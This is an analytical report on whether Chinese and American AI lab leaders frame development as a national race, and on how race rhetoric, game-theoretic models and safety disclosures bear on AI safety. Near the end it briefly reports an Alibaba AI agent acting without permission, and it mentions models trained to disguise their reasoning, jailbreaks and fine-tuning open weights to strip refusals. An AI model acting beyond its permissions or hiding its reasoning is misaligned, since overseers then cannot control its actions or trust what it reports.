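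Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced Chinese models, although company heads told Graylin that nobody had pressed them to stop releasing their models' weights. If Beijing does restrict open releases, founders who believe in them would probably object or go quiet, while those who were following the official line would start to praise caution.

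## Does it mirror what American lab leaders say?

American AI companies also present their work as a service to the nation, often in documents written for officials in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic have both explained their views on China at length, so readers can compare their arguments with those of Liang Wenfeng, Tang Jie and other heads of Chinese AI companies.

### Amodei's case for the chip controls

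About a week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Amodei, 2025) that the release was no reason to relax the chip controls. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. The American models he compared with DeepSeek's V3 were about a year old, and he took V3 to be worse by a factor of two, so training it for an eighth of their cost would be normal, even without a breakthrough.

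He said cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought China might smuggle tens of thousands of chips but was unlikely to get millions that way. If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such AI at first, and they might make their lead permanent by using AI to build better AI. If China got the chips, it could put more talent and money into military uses and perhaps take the lead in everything.

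The argument depends heavily on the date, since a few years' delay would give China time to make more of its own chips. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the further problem that China could probably steal the first such models almost at once. A chip shortage would then limit how much China could use the models, but would not stop it from getting them.

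NBC DFW quotes Amodei as saying that he doesn't view DeepSeek's staff "themselves as adversaries". He thought they seemed to be smart, curious researchers, but beholden to an authoritarian government that had violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad.

### OpenAI's proposals and its account of Zhipu

Six weeks later OpenAI sent proposals to the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, wanted American AI built on democratic principles to prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built by the Chinese Communist Party. He thought R1 was no better than several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

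Lehane used China to support requests that OpenAI had commercial reasons to make anyway. He asked Washington to override state AI laws, which are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He wanted tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees for AI infrastructure, and warned that investors' money would otherwise go to projects backed by the Party. If Chinese developers could train on any data while American companies lost the right to use copyrighted works, he wrote, the race would be "effectively over". The document is therefore better evidence of which arguments OpenAI expected to work in Washington than of how much it feared China.

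Lehane also called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, though Liang's hedge fund was paying for it at the time. Lehane was right that Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over user data, but that does not amount to state control.

OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front*, published in its newsletter for Washington in June 2025, says the Chinese Communist Party's pursuit of AI leadership has a physical "front line" in the countries that adopt Chinese systems. Zhipu was offering governments in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa their own language models, hardware made with Huawei, and advice on governing AI. According to OpenAI, the aim was to lock in Chinese systems and standards before American or European rivals could do the same.

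OpenAI was selling a similar programme to foreign governments, OpenAI for Countries, and noted that some Chinese media called Zhipu's offer China's answer to it. Three months earlier, Lehane had urged Washington to get as much of the world as possible building on American technology. The two sales strategies are nearly the same, but the companies described them differently. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, said he hoped to "contribute China's AI power to the world", and OpenAI quoted this in an article about an opponent's advance.

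### Distillation and the two futures of 2028

In February 2026 both American companies accused Chinese ones of copying their models. OpenAI told the House of Representatives committee on China in a letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Liang had used almost the same word in 2024 when he urged Chinese engineers to do original research, whereas OpenAI was accusing his company of taking its work. The letter's title, which Mahmood cites in testimony to the same committee, refers to "American-Led, Democratic AI".

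Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) came 11 days after OpenAI's letter and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company. Anthropic warned that copied models would probably lose their safeguards and that authoritarian governments could use them for hacking and surveillance. It also said copying made fast Chinese progress look like proof that the chip controls had failed. Large-scale copying also takes chips, so Anthropic saw distillation as another reason for the controls.

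This reasoning is a little too convenient. Amodei had said that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important, and Anthropic then drew much the same conclusion when Chinese labs succeeded by copying. Both arguments could be right, but Anthropic did not say in either case what kind of Chinese progress would count against the controls. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came so close to the best American models that distillation alone is hard to defend as the explanation.

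Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) described two possible futures. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, closes the loophole for foreign data centres and hinders distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does too little and Chinese models trail by only a few months. The Chinese Communist Party then uses AI for repression and hacking, while cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. Anthropic wanted the first future and called for policies it thought would lead to it.

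In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to Anthropic presenting only two futures, and mocks the company for moving its deadline from Amodei's 2026 or 2027 to 2028. The second complaint is a bit unfair, because Anthropic said only that it expected such AI to have arrived by 2028. Ding's argument about speed is better. Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability within weeks, but Ding found that armed forces took decades to absorb electricity. He concedes that self-improving AI might spread faster. If it doesn't, a lead of a year or two matters much less than Anthropic thinks.

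### Six points of comparison

| Question | Anthropic and OpenAI | Heads of the four Chinese companies | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | Whether democracies or the Communist Party shape powerful AI; military power | Whether China invents or only applies (Liang); how widely people use AI (Tsai); human progress (Wu) | No |
| Do they call the other country a danger? | Yes, its government, but not its people | No | No |
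| Do they invoke political values? | Yes, democracy against authoritarianism | They praise openness and shared benefits, but not a political system | Slightly |
| What do they ask of government? | Strict chip controls and action on distillation; OpenAI also wants lighter rules and money for infrastructure | Very little in public | No |
| What do they say about open release? | OpenAI wants both open and closed models; Anthropic warns of misuse | Mostly that it is a contribution to the world | Partly |
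| Is safety part of the national argument? | Yes, they present Chinese AI as less safe, and Anthropic says an American lead would help | No | No |

The claim that Chinese AI heads mirror American lab leaders fits poorly on these questions but better on the size of the gap. Amodei thought that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in May 2026 he put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Liang gave his investors figures from six months to two years that same month.

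The two sides also agree that chips are the main reason for the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That is close to Liang's estimate that China uses a twentieth as much compute as America, although his figure compares countries' use rather than companies' production. Anthropic also cites Chinese executives' complaints about the shortage as evidence that the controls work, so an executive who speaks frankly about chips, as Lin Junyang did in Beijing, gives American companies an argument for restricting his supply.

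But Liang hoped to shorten DeepSeek's lag, which he could do while American companies prospered. Anthropic, by contrast, wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is possible only if Chinese companies fall further behind than they are now. It is therefore describing a rivalry, even though it says it respects the Chinese people and hopes for peaceful relations.

Some of this difference probably comes from who is ahead, because companies in front worry about losing their lead and companies behind talk about closing the gap. Nobody knows how Liang would talk about American laboratories if DeepSeek had led them for three years.

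Both sides express national pride, as Eddie Wu did when he praised Alibaba's new chip and Liang did when he spoke of a "historic mission". Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, went further and said that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. Both sides also borrow official language. Lehane opened his proposals with a sentence about America's "global dominance" from one of President Trump's executive orders, and Chinese founders repeat the state's phrase about self-reliance.

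Both sides want more compute, but their requests to government differ more than one might expect. In a second submission to the White House, OpenAI (2025) described chips, data, talent and energy as national resources that the American lead depends on. The closest public Chinese equivalent is Tang's hint that the government might help researchers. Chinese executives may ask for much more at closed meetings.

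Companies' attitudes to open release seem to depend mostly on what they sell, which explains their disagreement at least as well as nationality does. Lehane called open versus closed "a false choice" and thought open American models would help spread American technology. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, warned that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open one. But Axios reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, debuted with an open-weight model, and that Nvidia is expanding its family of open models, hoping to sell more chips. Alibaba has kept some of its models closed.

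The clearest difference is over safety. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without enough precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also thinks talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Ding doubts that a large American lead would necessarily make AI safer, and says tighter chip controls would damage the cooperation Anthropic wants.

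OpenAI drew the link more crudely. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property, and said this reflected the Party's attitude to American property rights. Weak safety training is a simpler explanation. In their best-known statements, the heads of the four Chinese companies don't make the matching claim that the world would be safer with China in the lead.

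### Exceptions on both sides

Joe Tsai said that nobody wins the AI race. In the United States, Anthropic made a similar point in 2026, writing that the word "race" is misleading because there is no finish line at which one side wins. It also named the adoption of AI at home as one of four fronts in the competition, and adoption is Tsai's favourite measure. But Tsai concluded that people should get on with using the technology, while Anthropic expected a continuing contest over whose values and rules prevail.

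Wu's 2025 speech on superintelligence is probably the Chinese statement that sounds most like those of American lab leaders. He promised something like the great leap in prosperity that Lehane expected from AGI. But Lehane then warned that China might overtake America, while Wu named no rival country.

Harsher language is easy to find in China outside these four companies. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst's reaction to its Mythos Preview model, which can find and exploit software flaws by itself. He wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. This is a rivalry claim because it treats an American success as a danger, but the analyst does not run an AI company, and Anthropic chose the quotation to support its own case. afraw also describes a wave of techno-nationalism on the Chinese internet after DeepSeek's success,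 when people called China's technological rise "national destiny".

These four companies may also be milder than the rest of Chinese industry. Most of them want foreign customers or developers, and a founder who sells mainly to the police or the armed forces would have less reason to be polite about America. The same applies to American companies that sell to their government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* mentions government contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and a $249 million defence deal for Scale. A few prominent texts show which arguments each side has made, but finding out how common those arguments are would require counting them across a large sample of speeches and interviews from both countries.

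### What Chinese executives cannot say

The main objection to the comparison is that Chinese executives cannot speak freely about politics, so their silence is weak evidence of moderation. Wang Xing of the delivery company Meituan, afraw recalls, drew official scrutiny in 2021 after posting a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as veiled criticism of the state. Many founders became afraid of saying the wrong thing and turned to technical jargon or said nothing. Amodei risks little by calling China's government authoritarian, but Liang could not safely say anything similar about it.

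This objection is strongest when applied to political values. A Chinese founder who compared the two systems honestly might get into trouble, so we can learn almost nothing from the lack of such comparisons. The objection is also strong for requests to government, because executives can make those in private.

It is weaker on rivalry. A founder who called American chip policy a threat to China would be in little danger at home, and a state newspaper might well put him on the front page. The heads of these companies have largely avoided such statements, and Liang did so even in a closed meeting with investors. Their restraint could still be commercial, or a response to Xi Jinping's emphasis on openness, so it is only weak evidence of moderate views.

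Safety is not a forbidden subject either. Anthropic itself says more and more researchers in China's AI labs are concerned about the risks. If Chinese executives thought a Chinese lead would make AI safer, they could probably say so.

Apart from censorship, the comparison is weakened by a difference in audience. Most of the American texts are attempts to persuade officials or lawmakers, while the fullest Chinese statements are interviews and a talk to investors. American companies also choose their words for the people in power. Chhabra told senators that the Biden administration had acted too slowly to protect America's lead, a safe criticism once its successor was in office. The proper counterpart to Lehane's letter would be whatever Liang told Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, or a request from Zhipu to a Chinese ministry for money and chips. Such a request might well describe American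 AI as a danger, because a foreign danger is a good reason for a government to spend money.

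## How could talk of a national race make AI development less safe?

Talk of a race affects safety only if people believe it and act on it. A company that thinks a rival is close behind may release a model before it finishes testing, and officials who think a rival is hostile may see no point in negotiating. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, treated race rhetoric as a risk in itself, because it might make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety.

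### From words to conduct

Beliefs about how large the gap is and what the rival would do if it won matter most. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), when both sides badly want to be first, they are likely to move money away from safety research, keep more secrets, and have less time to work out how to control powerful AI. Safety research across the two countries is also likely to become much harder.

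Boasting helped start a similar race in the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

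The boast explains only part of the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that the boast was false. Either the programme was hard to stop once started, or the Americans wanted the missiles for other reasons.

The founder of an AI company has less authority than Khrushchev had, and less room to exaggerate, except about models he has not released.

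### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rational teams would trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

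A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much it minds the other team winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that both teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing.

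1. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is about s − Δ.
2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
3. It holds back as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set s no higher than 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose s = 0.5, the follower would overtake, because it would expect a payoff of 0.3 from doing so and 0.25 from holding back. Halving the enmity lets the leader raise s to 0.8, which cuts the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Halving the lead instead limits s to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent.

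Nobody knows how to measure capability or safety in these units, so the percentages are not forecasts. The useful result is that a smaller lead and greater enmity both make the leader less careful.

### The four kinds of claim

A claim that China is catching up can lower the perceived Δ. If an American company with a lead of 0.2 believes its lead is only 0.1, it will choose s = 0.2 when its actual lead would have allowed 0.4. Other claims about the gap can raise the perceived Δ. An American company that believes Liang Wenfeng's estimate that China is up to two years behind, or Tang Jie's remark that the gap may be widening, has reason to take more time. OpenAI's warning to the White House that the American lead was narrow and shrinking encourages less safe development.

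The model has no separate variable for claims of independence, but such claims can change what people expect Δ to be later. If Chinese companies can do without Nvidia, the United States can't rely on export controls to preserve its lead.

A rivalry claim raises enmity, e. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the follower's, because the leader is already winning. In this model, American talk of beating China is therefore most dangerous if it makes the Chinese side, as the follower, mind an American victory more. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but worry that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. By the same reasoning, the lack of rivalry claims from the heads of the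 four Chinese companies is good for safety if it reflects what they and their government think.

A contribution claim may lower enmity (e), because losing matters less if the winner shares. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology and merging projects as ways to reduce enmity, and open models are a partial form of such sharing. Sharing has a drawback when the leader publishes its work, because the follower catches up and the gap between them (Δ) shrinks. Chinese companies are mostly behind when they publish, so this is less of a problem between the two countries.

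Listeners may also misread the claim. OpenAI, for example, treated such a claim from Zhipu's chairman as part of an opponent's advance. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* describes the general problem that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

### The case for a large lead

The same formula also supports the case for a larger US lead. With e at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for safety if necessary. Anthropic makes a similar case for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

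But if the campaign to win that lead also raises the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4 despite the larger lead. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington might not use its lead for safety, and that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not start a war to stop the United States.

A large gap between bitter rivals can be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a dynamic model by Stafford and colleagues in which a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard facing only a moderately hostile competitor does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Those who want both a long American lead and harsher language about China should therefore explain why a desperate follower would still be careful.

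### What the model leaves out

Commercial rivalry within each country is probably the most important omission. When several teams compete and know each other's capabilities, only the second-placed team limits how careful the leader can be. For the leading American company, that team is usually another American company, since the best Chinese models are about seven months behind. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the criticism that the actual race to AGI is between "predominantly US-headquartered companies". If so, a claim that China has gained a month or two should hardly change how carefully the leader tests its models.

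Extra competitors raise the risk even when they are not hostile foreigners. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity at 1, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives a 67 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 per cent for five, because the gap between the best two teams tends to be smaller when there are more of them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model in which companies in a fragmented industry move resources from safety to speed.

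Nobody regulates the teams either. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that the public discovers a developer's carelessness and refuses its products, leaving the developer with nothing. Governments could make such discoveries more likely or add penalties. Rendall and colleagues point out that this is much harder across borders, and that the Trump administration has cited the risk of falling behind as a reason not to regulate.

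Race talk can also affect safety by weakening regulation, even if no company changes its mind about Δ or e. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that describing AI as an arms race with China has led Americans to sacrifice domestic rules. A company can benefit from the arms-race argument in Washington without believing that China is close.

The assumption of a single winner also affects how dangerous a race appears. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead lets the winner's advantage vary from 0, where coming first brings no special benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. If Joe Tsai is right that nobody wins the AI race, the advantage is near 0 and developers have little to gain by skimping on safety. If AI can soon improve itself without people, as Anthropic fears, the advantage may be near 1.

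Finally, a team in the model can become safer only by slowing down. In practice, safety research can make precautions easier to take, and one country's results can help the other. Rendall and colleagues think joint research might succeed even if other agreements fail, because whoever finished first would then know more about controlling what it had built. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. At present, most sharing goes the other way, from the Chinese followers to the American leaders.

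### People playing a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, with 338 people playing a game in pairs. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

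The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

In an analysis not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. This was the best-supported result, and it fits the idea that beliefs about a rival's behaviour affect safety. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, but this result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and fell short of it in another.

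We can't conclude much about companies or governments from the experiment. Its players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The players also saw their opponent's real moves instead of hearing speeches about them.

### Does knowing the rival help?

Armstrong and colleagues found that information generally makes a race more dangerous. In their model, with two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if every team knows both capabilities. If this model is right, an executive who truthfully announces that he has nearly caught up would make the race more dangerous.

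The result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, with no role for luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker side win sometimes, which makes the advantage from cutting corners less certain. In their model, rivals compete harder when they learn that they are close and less when they learn that they are far apart. Overall, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer in the model than each side knowing only its own, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Leadership in AI has changed hands often among American companies, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far.

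Agreement is also easier when rivals can watch and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either company gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both companies' profits. The companies race when the risk is low, but self-interest alone makes them pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, so what each company expects of the other matters a great deal. Public statements could probably do the most good or harm at these levels.

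Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, because a company can build a large lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, an honest account of what each country's laboratories have built would make an agreement between them easier, even if it showed a small gap.

A company can know a rival's capabilities and still not trust it to stop. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each suspect the other will never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low enough, both race until there is a disaster, but if it is high, two rational companies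 are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse for a while, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

Claims about a rival country do the most damage to safety when they are false. Someone who wrongly persuades Americans that China would never slow down, or persuades the Chinese of the same about America, destroys the trust that would have allowed both countries to stop. If the warning is true, trusting the other country would be a mistake, and the speaker has done their own country a service. The best way to check such a warning is to look at what each country does when slowing down means giving something up, since both have reasons to describe themselves as careful.

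## Has it affected safety work at the Chinese labs?

DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba publish very little about testing their models for dangerous abilities. None of them has a public safety framework, meaning rules on which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does if a model has them. No public evidence shows that talk of catching up with the United States is the reason. Other explanations fit the facts at least as well, and the content of Chinese regulation fits them best.

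### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that include publishing a safety framework. Zhipu signed, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two years later, neither Zhipu nor the French company Mistral, which also signed, had published a framework, so the lapse is not limited to Chinese companies.

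All three Chinese companies have signed a domestic pledge dating from December 2024. It asks them to set up procedures for security incidents, tell the public what their models can do and where they fail, and join international discussions of AI safety. One expert who grades companies for the index dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". That criticism seems fair, because a company can promise openness without specifying which test result would stop a release.

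### What their model reports contain

The Future of Life Institute searched recent models' technical reports for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or break into computers. The reports for DeepSeek V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max mention no such tests. Zhipu released the same version of GLM-5 that it had put through its last round of safety tests, but gave no details of those tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 describes how nine biologists and two chemists probed the model for help with weapons.

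Zhipu reports that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real software. It presents the score as a measure of skill, not risk. The score could serve as both if Zhipu set a threshold at which it would add protections. The lack of such a threshold matters more because CAISI found that the next version, GLM-5.2, was closer to the American frontier in hacking than overall.

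The companies employ people to work on safety. Zhipu told the institute that its Safety Center has at least ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Alibaba divides the work between the Qwen team and a company-wide security team. Zhipu also said it had an internal strategy for the dangers of AGI, but it has not published the strategy. It agreed that people should be able to follow a model's reasoning and that developers should avoid training that teaches a model to disguise that reasoning.

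### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded the companies in six areas. The experts decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4.0 and a D 1.0. The table compares the results with the overall scores in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Neither edition covers Moonshot.

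| Company | Signed in Seoul | Public safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ | B- | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | F | C- | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | No | F | C- | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D- | F | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | D- | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F | Not graded | 0.33 |

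All three Chinese companies did better on current harms than on risk assessment. The current harms grade covers how models behave on safety benchmarks and how companies handle incidents. Zhipu and Alibaba were only one step below OpenAI's C in this category, and ahead of Meta's D-. One expert thought Alibaba's benchmark results were stronger than expected. The experts also noted that an Alibaba AI agent had acted without permission, but credited the company with handling the incident properly.

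Their models may therefore behave better than their disclosures suggest. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. A Chinese company that tests a model carefully and reports only to its regulator can get the same F as one that never tests. To reduce this bias, the institute gave its seven experts summaries of Chinese law. One of the experts, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing. The method still favours companies that publish a lot, and probably those that publish in English. DeepSeek and Alibaba put themselves at a further disadvantage by not answering the institute's survey, which Zhipu did answer.

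The institute is also not neutral about the industry. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But it gave failing grades to xAI and Mistral, which are not Chinese, as well as to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55 in seven months, but this is less alarming given that xAI's fell by 0.52. Changes in the method may explain part of both drops, because the institute added military use and serious incidents to its list and brought in a new expert. However, Anthropic's score hardly moved, so the changes did not lower every company's score.

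### Chinese institutions that test models

China has no single equivalent of CAISI. In the Shanghai reports by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo describes a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that share the work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks, and has begun to treat safety as an engineering problem from training to release. Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing studies catastrophic risks, including those from AI systems that act with little supervision.

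The network has expertise but little power over companies. Triolo found hardly any public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand to see a model from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging competitors. Open weights let any of these institutions test a Chinese model thoroughly, but only after its public release.

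### What the leaders say about the dangers

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has taken a stronger public position than the heads of the leading American laboratories. He signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed too, but none of those companies' leaders did, according to the Future of Life Institute.

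Signing has required little of Zhang, since no government has imposed such a ban and Zhipu still pursues AGI. Three months after he signed, his co-founder Tang Jie told the AGI-Next summit that better memory and continual learning might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans". The two positions are compatible if superintelligence means something far beyond that, though the boundary is hard to define. Still, Zhang's signature is evidence that an executive can both speak of Chinese independence and worry about advanced AI.

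Tang also wanted models to explain why they produced an answer and what their goals are, according to ChinaTalk's translation. This would be useful for safety, because people could compare what a model says about itself with what it does. But Tang presented it as a step towards more capable AI. He somewhat favoured trying to build self-aware machines, which he said some of the experts present opposed.

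At the same summit, Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, gave the clearest argument against stopping. He quoted his company's model, Kimi, on what civilisation would lose by giving up AGI, and the summary of his talk includes the line "we cannot allow fear to bring progress to a halt." It is unclear which of these words are Yang's, and he may have quoted his own chatbot partly as a joke. The argument is weak because a laboratory can slow down or test for longer without giving up AGI. It is also not a nationalist argument, since it appeals to human civilisation and an American company could use it equally well.

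Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu both want AI to help build better AI. The index's experts criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for racing towards the same goal, because people might permanently lose control of systems that improve themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI at least publish research on that danger, but in June neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had a public strategy for dealing with it.

### Replies to American calls for a slowdown

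American companies said in 2026 that they would support slowing down only if Chinese companies did the same, so the views of people in the Chinese industry matter. The most useful account of those views comes from Alvin Wang Graylin's conversations in Shanghai in July, though he does not name the people he quotes, so their answers do not commit any company.

Graylin found them willing to cooperate but doubtful that the United States would keep an agreement. Several developers said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips, because labs that are short of compute are more likely to cut corners. This argument serves their interest in getting chips, and they could just as easily use the extra chips to train larger models. Offering them compute reserved for safety tests would be a good way for the United States to find out how serious they are.

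Several people raised, unprompted, the idea of an international standard for safety testing modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Graylin thinks Beijing would be more receptive to joint work against hackers and makers of biological or chemical weapons than to proposals about AI escaping human control. If he is right, an American call to pause because of self-improving AI is based on the worry that Chinese officials are less likely to share.

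There are signs that this is changing. Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" over AI in his Shanghai speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but she warns in DigiChina's forum that he may not mean what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

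### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how people use it, ban a user, strengthen a filter or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such an order works only because customers don't have their own copies of the model.

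An order to withdraw Kimi K3 would achieve much less. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep, copy and run them without Moonshot's knowledge. They can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on their own examples until it stops refusing dangerous requests. If researchers discover next year that K3 can help with something terrible, Moonshot can publish a warning and a safer successor, but the old copies will still work. The model's size is some protection because few people can afford the hardware to run it, but the cost would not stop a foreign government or a criminal group that can rent servers.

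Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The thin reports from DeepSeek and Zhipu are therefore more worrying than the same reports would be from a company that only sells access.

Chinese laboratories mostly defend openness by pointing to the people who benefit. Lin Junyang said at AGI-Next that friends in Pakistan kept asking Alibaba's Qwen team to support Urdu because no large model served them, and that phone makers wanted a model small enough for their devices. These are good reasons to release small models, which are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but much weaker reasons to release a laboratory's most capable model, because a less capable one can meet these needs.

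Zhou Jingren of Alibaba Cloud said that open models stop a few giants from controlling the technology. This bears on safety, because concentrated power is a danger and open weights reduce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument in 2024, adding that outsiders can inspect an open model for faults. By July 2025 he was saying that Meta had to be careful about what it released openly. He may have had commercial reasons for the change, but the argument for open models does get harder to make as models become more dangerous.

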